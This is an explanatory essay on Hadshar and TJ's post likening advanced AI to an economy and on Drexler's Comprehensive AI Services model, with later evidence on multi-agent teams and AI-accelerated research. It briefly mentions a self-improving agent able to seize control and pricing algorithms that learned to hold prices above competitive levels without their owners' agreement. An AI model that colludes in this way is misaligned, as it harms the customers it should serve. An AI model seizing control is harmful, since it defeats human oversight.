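# "The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems": the 2022 post by Rose Hadshar and TJ

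## The post, its authors and the model it explains

"The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems" is a short essay that Rose Hadshar and TJ posted on 15 November 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums where researchers discuss the risks of AI. They suggest picturing AI systems much more capable than those of the time as an economy, in which many specialised providers supply services to people and to one another. Writers on AI safety had often pictured a single powerful machine that has its own goals and reasons about how to reach them. Hadshar and TJ use the analogy to introduce a long and difficult 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which he argued that general machine intelligence could take the form of a large collection of cooperating services. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

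TJ, the second author, posts on the forums as "particlemania" and uses they/them pronouns. TJ describes themself as a former research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a co-founder of PIBBSS, a programme that brings scholars of natural and social systems into AI safety. TJ did the original thinking, mostly in 2020 and 2021, and Hadshar, a former project manager at the same institute, joined for the writing in 2022, according to *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, the pair's introduction to a series that the post was to open.

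Hadshar and TJ thank both Drexler and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher whom readers sometimes mistake for the second author, for numerous conversations. They also quote Kulveit in a footnote on the intellectual roots of CAIS. There, Kulveit contrasts CAIS with agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making. In Kulveit's view, CAIS comes from engineering, physics and a feeling for continuous change, while agent foundations feels closer to science, mathematics and discrete symbols. This helps explain why an economic analogy suits CAIS. An engineer sees AI as a range of products with costs, components and successive versions, and economists already have ways of reasoning about products.

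### The picture that Drexler opposed

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", because they could design still better ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that such feedback could occur but disputes the common idea of what would drive it.

In the common view, AI improvement is driven by a unitary agent, a single AI system that pursues its own goals across all kinds of tasks. As Hadshar and TJ reconstruct the reasoning, some intermediate goals would be useful to a system above a certain level of capability for almost any final goal. Greater intelligence is one of them, since a cleverer system is better at nearly everything. The system therefore has a reason to redesign itself. The redesigned system has the same reason and more skill, so the process repeats and may accelerate.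 For a long treatment of the dangers, Drexler refers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They centre on a machine whose workings people cannot see and which they may be unable to control.

Drexler's objection starts with the rational agent, which chooses whatever scores highest on a numerical ranking of outcomes. Theorists first developed this idea as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Engineers do not have to build AI this way, and Drexler saw little sign that they were. He wrote the text as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, when most people used AI to translate sentences, recognise faces or voices, or rank search results. The evidence at the time favoured separate services, so the date matters when reading the text today.

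### AI services and the whole they form

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a person or another system. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines the term more precisely as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An open-ended agent has no such limits on what it pursues or for how long.

Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned a text in one language into a text in another. An excellent translator may still need very broad knowledge for this narrow task, because people write about everything; Drexler mentions psychology, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering. If developers train the system for quality and also penalise wasted computation, training will favour systems that spend all their computation on translating. A plan for the future of the world would be of no use to such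 a system, and Drexler sees little to gain from describing it as an agent with preferences about that future. He concludes that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not in itself lead to strategic behaviour. This conclusion applies to systems whose developers really do hold them to a bounded task. It is much less reassuring about a system trained to achieve distant results by any means available.

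In CAIS, building the translator is a separate task for separate services. A translation system need not contain the means to build one, just as a car need not contain a car factory. Drexler thinks this separation is useful in practice because developers can test a stable product at length before they release it.

The model is comprehensive because it includes services that develop other services. If a customer wants something that no existing service provides, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, others design, build and test a system, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. With enough of these services, the collection could perform any task that a general intelligence could, although no single component could perform them all. General intelligence in CAIS is thus a property of the whole system, including its capacity to extend itself. Drexler calls the services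 "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that their coverage approaches completeness with no particular date at which it becomes complete.

Some customers will want agents that plan and act in the world, and Drexler counts these among the products that AI services can supply. He claims that AI progress does not need a self-transforming agent to drive it, and that such an agent would add little value once the services exist. He presents CAIS as both a description of how AI development already works and a recommendation for how it should continue. The economic analogy also combines description and recommendation.

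### The analogy step by step

Hadshar and TJ take an economy to be the sum of the production, distribution, trade and consumption of goods and services. Their argument has five steps:

1. People want the economy to serve human needs and preferences, and to some extent it does.
2. People want advanced AI to serve human needs and preferences as well.
3. If AI development goes right, advanced AI will therefore have a function similar to that of the economy.
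4. Whether or not it goes right, AI will probably become so closely integrated with the economy that the two are hard to tell apart.
5. It is therefore reasonable to imagine advanced AI on the model of an economy, and to use what economists know to reason about the forces that might shape it.

The statements about what people want give the conclusion very little support, because two things can have the same purpose and work in entirely different ways. A central planning ministry and a free market may both exist to meet human needs, but nobody would predict the behaviour of one from that of the other. A single benevolent superintelligence would also serve human needs, and that is the picture Hadshar and TJ want to replace.

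The prediction that AI and the economy will merge gives a stronger reason to apply economics to AI. If companies build, sell and rent AI systems, then costs, competition and demand will influence which systems exist, and economic knowledge would apply to those systems directly, without an analogy. But the prediction leaves open how AI systems will be organised internally. A car factory operates in a market, yet its managers run it by giving instructions, not by holding auctions. A very large AI system might likewise trade with the rest of the world while pursuing one set of goals internally. To argue that AI will resemble an economy as well as operate in one, Hadshar and TJ need a further reason to expect AI systems to specialise. They look for it in the reasons why no single monopoly runs the human economy.

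Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The analogy between a translation program and a translation agency therefore needs only their relations to customers, suppliers and rivals to match, though the two may have almost nothing else in common.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes how the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy as a table. One column holds the familiar case, here the economy, and the other holds the case under study, advanced AI. Horizontal relations pair items across the columns, such as a company with an AI service, or a global monopoly with a single superintelligent agent. Vertical relations connect facts within a column. For example, specialisation lowers a company's costs, which leads customers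 to buy from it. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, objected that Hesse relied too heavily on the horizontal relations, and he built his own theory around the vertical ones. Bartha's emphasis is more useful here, because pairing companies with AI services supports a prediction only if the causes that keep companies specialised also act on AI.

Analogies differ greatly in strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives examples of both strong and weak ones. Engineers can run water through pipes to predict the stresses in a planned structure under twisting, because the equations for the two problems have the same form. Within the limits of idealisation, that is as good as a proof. Other analogies give their conclusions only minimal plausibility. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what was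 known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tested whether it explained a large number of facts. The encyclopedia notes that some historians dispute that Darwin reasoned this way, but his letter is a fair example of what a modest analogy can do. Nobody has equations that govern both national economies and advanced AI, so the economic analogy can make CAIS worth investigating and suggest where to look, but the evidence has to come from AI systems.

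Hadshar and TJ call the analogy a "generative intuition", a rough idea that helps a reader see why someone might arrive at CAIS, and they warn that such intuitions are imprecise. They add that CAIS also has roots outside economics. They decline to say whether anyone holds the view of the self-improving agent as they summarise it. This is fair to the people they might have misrepresented, but it leaves a newcomer unable to judge how far CAIS departs from what other researchers believed in 2022.

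### Markets inside computers

Hadshar and TJ believe that thinking about economies was one source of Drexler's model, though they don't claim it was the main one. They point to *Markets and Computation*, a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller three decades before the CAIS report. In it, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that large computer systems should run as markets. They called such systems "agoric", after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city.

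An agoric system consists of "objects", which can range from a small routine to a whole database. Objects cannot read or tamper with each other's contents, and they exchange information only by mutual consent. They pay the owners of processor time and storage for what they use. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves and may add a royalty for its author, so the end user pays for everything. When many objects need the same resource, its price rises, which gives those with low-value uses for it a reason to give it up. No central program has to track the needs of every other program. Miller and Drexler took this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let a society use more knowledge than any one person has.

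Miller and Drexler thought computing and economics were similar enough to justify importing economic models into computing, "at least on a trial basis", but they also described where the likeness fails. Information is not used up as coal is. An owner can copy a specialised program almost instantly, and can discard the copies without the suffering that layoffs cause. A computer can make a rule impossible to break, whereas a legal system can only punish those who break it. They inferred that a form of organisation that fails among people may work among programs. Arrangements that are rare in the human economy could therefore be common among machines, which is a reason not to forecast AI by simply applying economics.

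Miller and Drexler also wrote that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone", because human markets consist of intelligent participants and it was an open question whether simple programs could trade competently. They expected objects to group themselves into centrally directed "firms" rather than rely purely on markets, because for small transactions the costs of advertising, negotiation and accounting would far exceed the gains from trade.

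Miller and Drexler's paper comes closest to CAIS when it discusses the intelligence of whole systems. They proposed to measure a society's intelligence as a test measures a person's, by the range of goals it can achieve when others set them and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By that standard the computer industry far surpasses any individual, although the industry as a whole typically has no goals. They concluded that intelligence is separable from individuality, consciousness and will. Drexler's later model applies much the same idea to a world of AI services. Hadshar and TJ use the economy as an aid to thinking about AI, whereas Miller and Drexler proposed a design for software in which programs really pay one another. Nothing in Hadshar and TJ's argument requires AI services to have money or prices.

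### The missing second part

Hadshar and TJ twice refer readers to a part 2, which seems never to have appeared. The list of posts under their introduction to the series contains only this one, and the Alignment Forum's copy of the introduction mentions no other. Hadshar's posts up to March 2025, under the name rosehadshar, include no sequel either. By then the original had 28 points from readers' votes and no comments. The closest thing to a continuation is TJ's *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* (2023), which grew partly out of the same work on CAIS, though TJ does not present it as the second part.

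Hadshar and TJ promised to discuss whether the economic argument holds at every level of intelligence. Companies specialise under human limits, such as slow learning and the difficulty of coordinating large organisations. Hadshar and TJ allow that, beyond some threshold of capability, a single AI system might suddenly gain from combining tasks that had been more efficient to keep separate.

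## Why there might be many AI services instead of one system

Whether such a threshold exists depends on what keeps companies specialised today and whether the same costs would apply to AI. Drexler's critics argued over both questions in 2019, and economists took them up again in 2025.

### Specialisation, scope and coordination costs

Hadshar and TJ argue that there is no global monopoly because specialisation is efficient. An organisation can often buy a service for less than it would spend developing the ability itself. A family business would do badly if it tried to manufacture its own smartphones, and few big companies would gain from hiring engineers to build a private search engine.

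Economies of scope, by contrast, favour a single system. They are the savings from producing different things together instead of separately. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of producing A and B separately, and C(A,B) is the cost of producing them together, economies of scope exist when C(A,B) < C(A) + C(B). For example, a petrol station that has already paid for its building and staff can sell snacks at little extra cost, and a factory that makes women's shoes can add a men's line.

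Such savings have limits, or one company would end up making everything. Hadshar and TJ give coordination costs as part of the reason. Getting separate people, firms or systems to work together takes resources, and it takes more as an organisation grows. At some size, prices carry information about needs and shortages more efficiently than reports to a head office do. Drexler similarly claims that an AI service will do better to coordinate with other specialised services than to learn every task itself.

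This argument is incomplete because coordination costs also arise between companies, which have to find suppliers, agree contracts and check deliveries. High coordination costs therefore don't by themselves favour small organisations. A company stays specialised only if dealing with outsiders costs less than doing the same work itself, after accounting for the savings from combining different kinds of work. The same comparison would determine whether AI stays divided into many services.

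Hadshar and TJ use this reasoning to answer a common argument about "tool AI", meaning AI that gives answers or suggestions and leaves the action to a person. The argument is that developers will keep turning tools into agents, because a system that acts for itself is more useful than one that waits for a human. They attribute to CAIS the reply that this may be true, but each increase in agency has drawbacks, and specialising and coordinating will tend to be more efficient.

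The reply does not separate agency from breadth, but a system can have one without the other. A system can work unsupervised for days on one bounded task, such as repairing a program, while a system that only answers questions can cover every subject. Economies of scope affect how many tasks one system learns, but have little bearing on how much freedom its owner gives it. Agents can also become easier to build. Reviewing his own report in 2023, Drexler wrote that language models had made general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though AI services reduced their value.

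### When one model can learn many tasks

Also in 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, which had become extremely wasteful. He did not blame Drexler for the omission, since the report came out only months after the method of adapting language models became popular.

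In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while creating a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The totals are then:

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
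| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

This is a very large economy of scope, because nearly all the cost is shared across tasks. If F is the shared cost, a is the cost of adapting the model to one task, and s is the cost of automating one task separately, the general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds F/(s − a). In Barnett's example that number is 1. If the shared cost were five times as high, it would be 5, which is still tiny compared with the number of tasks in an economy, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. It fails only if adapting the model costs nearly as much as automating the task separately, and the many uses of a single language model are good evidence that it doesn't.

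Barnett also concluded that automation could come suddenly, since a society that has paid the $999 billion can automate almost everything soon afterwards. In Barnett's view, only a few firms could afford to make the best models, so AI development would be highly concentrated even if the finished services were varied.

He still expected some specialisation to survive, because general models cost more to run. A developer pays for training once but pays for computation every time a customer uses the system. Translation may need far less computation than running a company, so it makes sense to adapt a general model to translation and then compress it. If the compact version cost an extra $1 billion to make and saved one cent a page, it would pay for itself after 100 billion pages. Developers would therefore make compact versions for popular tasks and keep using the general model for rare ones.

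Drexler's answer in the same year was that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill. He admitted that he had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, whereas language models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with one technology. Developers still adapted these models to particular tasks with extra training and instructions, which improved performance and lowered costs. This supports the idea of many services, but not the post's reason for expecting them, which is that learning a second skill takes a lot of resources. In Drexler's update, a model can add a second skill easily, and services are separate because of how people choose to use it.

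### Make or buy

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) defended Drexler by comparing the fear of one dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He wrote that most scholars today don't expect that even of unregulated firms, and research on "make or buy" decisions explains why. A firm benefits from making something itself if the work must fit closely with its central decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks people have long overestimated how easily huge firms form, and that beginning programmers make a similar mistake about large programs with little internal structure.

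Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose review Hanson quotes, argued instead from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained "end-to-end", as a single piece from raw input to final output, had outperformed systems assembled from separately designed stages. Shah expected collections of services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to outperform those services at most tasks once someone could build one.

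In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) explained why AI services might be hard to separate. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so services that need similar abilities might work better as one system. If the services stayed separate, something would have to combine them for each new task, and that would require a broad understanding of the world. Ngo allowed that advanced AI could have internal parts, but he doubted that parts with roles people had specified, or could even understand, would compete with parts that emerged in training.

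Ngo's example fits Hanson's own test rather well. Understanding an idea and writing about it have to be constantly adjusted to each other, and nobody could write a useful contract between the two, so a firm would keep them together. The disagreement is over how much of the economy's work is like that. Developments since 2019 support Shah and Ngo's view of the effort involved in learning, because one model now does what once took many. Hanson's point about the structure of very large undertakings is harder to dismiss, since a model that can do every task in a project still needs some way to organise it.

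### Would coordination still limit size?

AI might remove the limits on firms if those limits come from human failings. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, imagined a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that share its chief executive's aims. Human firms spend heavily on monitoring staff and on the consequences of private ambition, and these costs grow faster than the number of people. Dai's company would avoid nearly all of them. Copies of one AGI could ask each other for honest information. Merged businesses could supply each other at cost, whereas separate monopolies would each add a mark-up and so lose worthwhile sales. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy.

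Shah replied that shared aims don't make a large plan easy to communicate. In his experience of big companies, the trouble was more that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand than that he disagreed with it. He added that Dai's argument does not apply to CAIS, where each service is optimised for its own task, so its aims may conflict with those of other services. Dai accepted this but argued that a system without such conflicts would have an advantage over CAIS, so competition would push the world away from CAIS.

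To address the remaining costs, Dai suggested a company of semi-independent divisions whose chief looks for the rare cases where coordinating them would help. Shah came away more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem in firms, though Dai still had some doubt. The argument also assumes that developers can give AI workers reliably shared aims, a problem that much AI safety research is trying to solve.

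Economists have since reached similar conclusions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. They also generally dislike work, so employers have to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk.

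Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. Firms have more reason to merge when AI lowers the cost of keeping unrelated capabilities in one organisation, and when different markets come to value similar capabilities, for example because skill learned in one field transfers to another. At a certain point, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. This is very close to the threshold that worried Hadshar and TJ, although the model shows only that such a jump can follow from its assumptions.

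The information side of the argument goes back to Hayek, whose account of prices also inspired Miller and Drexler's computer markets. Hayek held that useful knowledge is local, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge of which stock is spare and what the customers like, and that no planner can collect all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection to centralization by turning more local knowledge into data that can be shared, and by letting a headquarters process more of it.

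They build a model with one headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset such as a café. Headquarters can handle K of the assets at once. Directing assets together multiplies the return on further investment in them by λ, and α is the share of that return, before the multiplication, that a manager could get without headquarters. As long as local knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should own the assets. Once it can be, central ownership is certain to produce more if

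λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can handle only two of them, but only about 1.24 if AI lets it handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They allow for exceptions: a Mars lander has to decide for itself because radio signals take minutes to reach it, and people or laws may require human control. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

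### One model, one running system or one owner

"One AI" can mean one trained model, which many systems can run; one running system, with a single memory and plan; or one owner, who can control any number of systems. Comparing a superintelligent agent to a global monopoly mixes these meanings together, although the arguments for them differ. The costs Barnett describes favour one model, Shah and Ngo give reasons to expect one running system, and the economists' work on firms is about one owner.

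One reader of Barnett's post argued that the industry was moving towards a unified agent, since all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 had the same values and memories. Barnett answered that the copies had no common plan and that GPT-4 was still a bounded service. Another reader recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the entire CAIS ecosystem on one floor of the AI company DeepMind. CAIS is therefore compatible with a single owner, and probably with a single model, but not with a single running system that does everything.

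In September 2026 OpenAI gave an example of many AI workers under one owner. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents found the proof, all running on an advanced model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, told some to look for a proof and others for a counterexample, and let the groups share what they found, according to Business Today (2026).

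The search took about 88 hours. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

This was a division of labour inside a firm. OpenAI chose the problem, assigned the roles and paid a bill that its executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents did not trade with one another. Their success also doesn't show whether 10,000 agents did better than one agent would have with the same computing power.

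### Teams of agents against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that kind of comparison on smaller tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task type and form of organisation, keeping the tools, instructions and total number of steps allowed the same. They compared a single agent with independent agents whose answers were pooled at the end, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and teams whose members had an orchestrator but could also communicate directly.

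The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because team members could research different sources in parallel. In a planning test based on Minecraft, every form of team did worse than a single agent. Independent agents scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the materials. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

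Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They offer this as a practical rule, and the statistical evidence for the exact threshold is weak. If the tendency holds, people will have less reason to divide work among agents as models improve, which weakens the case for expecting an economy of specialised services.

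A team of AI agents can do worse than a single agent partly because messages lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a theorem from information theory which implies that the messages a team derives from some material cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material itself. When they allowed single agents and teams the same amount of reasoning, single agents came first or statistically tied for first at every level except the lowest, which was too low for useful reasoning. The theorem assumes that the single agent makes full use of the material, so teams can catch up when the material is too long or noisy for one agent to do that.

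The theorem also assumes that one agent can see everything, but Hayek argued that nobody can. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a matching result: discussion can add information only if the agents start with different evidence. Different evidence was not enough in one experiment, where debating agents who each had part of the evidence scored below random guessing among four options.

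Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine earlier studies and found that many apparent gains from teamwork came from making more attempts. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer from one model, the team did no better than a model that answered several times and took a vote. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, debates among five agents 71.5%, and simple votes among five answers 74.7%.

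*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found that a team of specialised agents did much worse than a single agent at customer service, even though the work seems suited to specialists. In about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, the success rate of a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Poor design explained some of the gap, since the orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change records. Without a limit on spending, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

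These failures support Shah's reply to Dai. The agents in such teams had no careers to protect and no reason to mislead each other, yet coordination costs were still high. But these costs don't support Hadshar and TJ's argument, in which coordination costs stop a large organisation from absorbing its suppliers. In these experiments, they make it better not to divide the work in the first place, unless agents can do the parts in parallel.

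The evidence is narrow because Tran and Kiela built each team from copies of a single model, as did Yang and Shi, and Kim and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. These studies compared one running system with several, but did not test whether a cheap model trained for one job can stay in use alongside an expensive general one, the case in which Barnett expected specialisation to last.

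## AI research as reinvestment, and people as consumers

Hadshar and TJ use their analogy to explain how an economy of AI services could supply better AI as one of its products, and to describe the position of the people AI serves. They consider these the analogy's two most important applications.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Hadshar and TJ describe recursive improvement, meaning AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, as continuous reinvestment in research. A country can use some of the machine tools it makes to produce more and better ones. Growth comes from owners putting part of their output back into production, not from any tool rebuilding itself. Drexler opposed a different picture, in which a single agent keeps redesigning itself. Either process could lead to an intelligence explosion, and Hadshar and TJ do not claim that reinvestment would be slower.

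Drexler argues that if advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. In practice, researchers hand part of their work to existing AI systems, which helps them build better ones. The better systems can take over more of the work and help researchers build the next generation. Each system can stay unchanged after its release until a successor replaces it. Drexler's examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs should search through.

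Drexler thinks the loop doesn't need a self-modifying agent, because AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. A system that could improve itself could also build other AI systems, so developers could use it for ordinary research before it had the wider skills needed to seize control.

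### How reinvestment compounds

Hadshar and TJ give no equation for this process, so the following one is an addition to their argument. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that research effort rises in proportion to A because AI does the research. Progress then follows

dA/dt = cA^k,

where c is a constant, and the growth rate is cA^(k − 1). If a unit of effort always produced the same percentage improvement, k would be 2. But researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first. If the effort needed for a 1% improvement rises in proportion to A^d, then k = 2 − d. Growth speeds up when effort rises faster than difficulty, which makes k greater than 1, and slows down when difficulty rises faster.

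The table shows three cases in which A starts with a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| k | Growth rate after a 32-fold rise in A | Time for the first 32-fold rise | Time for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Doubles | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 1.0 | Stays the same | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.8 | Halves | 5 years | 10 years |

If k is 1.2, capability would become infinite after five years, so the equation must fail before then, for instance because chips or electricity run short. If k is 0.8, progress slows even though AI does ever more research. The same equation applies to an agent that rewrites itself and to a market in research services, so we can't tell from the speed of progress which of them is producing it.

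### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The fullest outside study of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

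The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubled pace does not necessarily mean that k is above 1, because a one-off gain from better tools could also double the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

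Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The calculation assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the two have contributed equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

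Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

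This reasoning also corrects the simple equation, in which AI supplies all the research effort. If experiments need computing power that does not grow with A, effective effort rises only with the square root of A, and k falls to 1.5 − d. Continued acceleration then depends much more on how fast companies can buy chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

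OpenAI has published more about how people and AI divide the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main result, that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents had taken on more of every kind of work since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. People still had to intervene at least once in over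 half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Much of this fits the services model, since researchers delegate bounded tasks while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Drexler expected this human role, arguing that people could guide research and monitor its products without taking part in every step, so oversight need not slow the research. Agents have also partly replaced an internal service at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

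However, a general agent inside one company supplies these services. Drexler expected research to draw on diverse, specialised tools, but OpenAI uses coding agents for everything from writing code to interpreting experiments. The agents also help to build the models that will replace them. Although no agent rewrites itself, this is closer to self-improvement than a market of independent suppliers would be. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 points further in that direction.

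Research tasks also seem more tightly connected than Drexler thought. OpenAI describes a process in which a failure at any step can hold up all the others. The work that AI does badly then limits the total gain. If 80% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only five times faster.

The idea of reinvestment explains what happened at OpenAI in August. After finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where the model could run. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Researchers moved computing power to the next best use, as investors do with capital.

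Drexler expected the ability to build AI to come before dangerous skills. Signs of serious hacking ability count against that order, because they appeared while agents still needed people to steer much of their longer research work.

### Customers and principals

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's. If AI systems are the agents and people are the principals, the problem is getting the systems to do what people want. Hadshar and TJ think that consumers and producers are the more natural comparison in CAIS, where AI services are producers that supply other AI services and ultimately people. Customers don't have to understand a producer's motives as long as they can recognise a bad result and go elsewhere.

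Hadshar and TJ are unsure whether the distinction matters in theory, since one relationship might reduce to the other at some level of abstraction. Their doubt is reasonable, because someone who pays a mechanic is both a customer and a principal who cannot tell whether the car needed the repair. In practice the remedies differ, since a principal monitors the agent or changes the agent's incentives, while a customer relies on competition.

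Competition between AI systems may be weaker than one would expect from the number of sellers. Hadfield and Koh discuss experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which introduced algorithmic pricing in 2017.

According to Hadshar and TJ, thinking about consumers and producers could help with "multi/multi" problems, in which many people deal with many AI systems. They take this concept from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 report by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger. They do not elaborate, but one fairly clear advantage is that a market can serve both vegetarians and meat-eaters without first settling their dispute, whereas it is hard to say what a single AI system should aim for on behalf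 of millions of people who disagree. However, markets are biased toward people with more money.

### When AI does the buying

The comparison becomes more complicated when people also delegate their role as consumers. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that recommend or buy products for people and can compare far more offers than their clients would. In the ideal market of economic theory, where finding and comparing offers takes no time or money, trade continues until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. AI buyers could bring real markets closer to that ideal, but only if they have accurate information about what their clients want, and people can't specify their preferences for every possible choice.

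Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. At given prices, the agent may buy the wrong things, as a person might by mistake. If many agents make mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want, and producers will then make the wrong things. This second harm does not arise if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the buyers' mistakes are independent and average zero.

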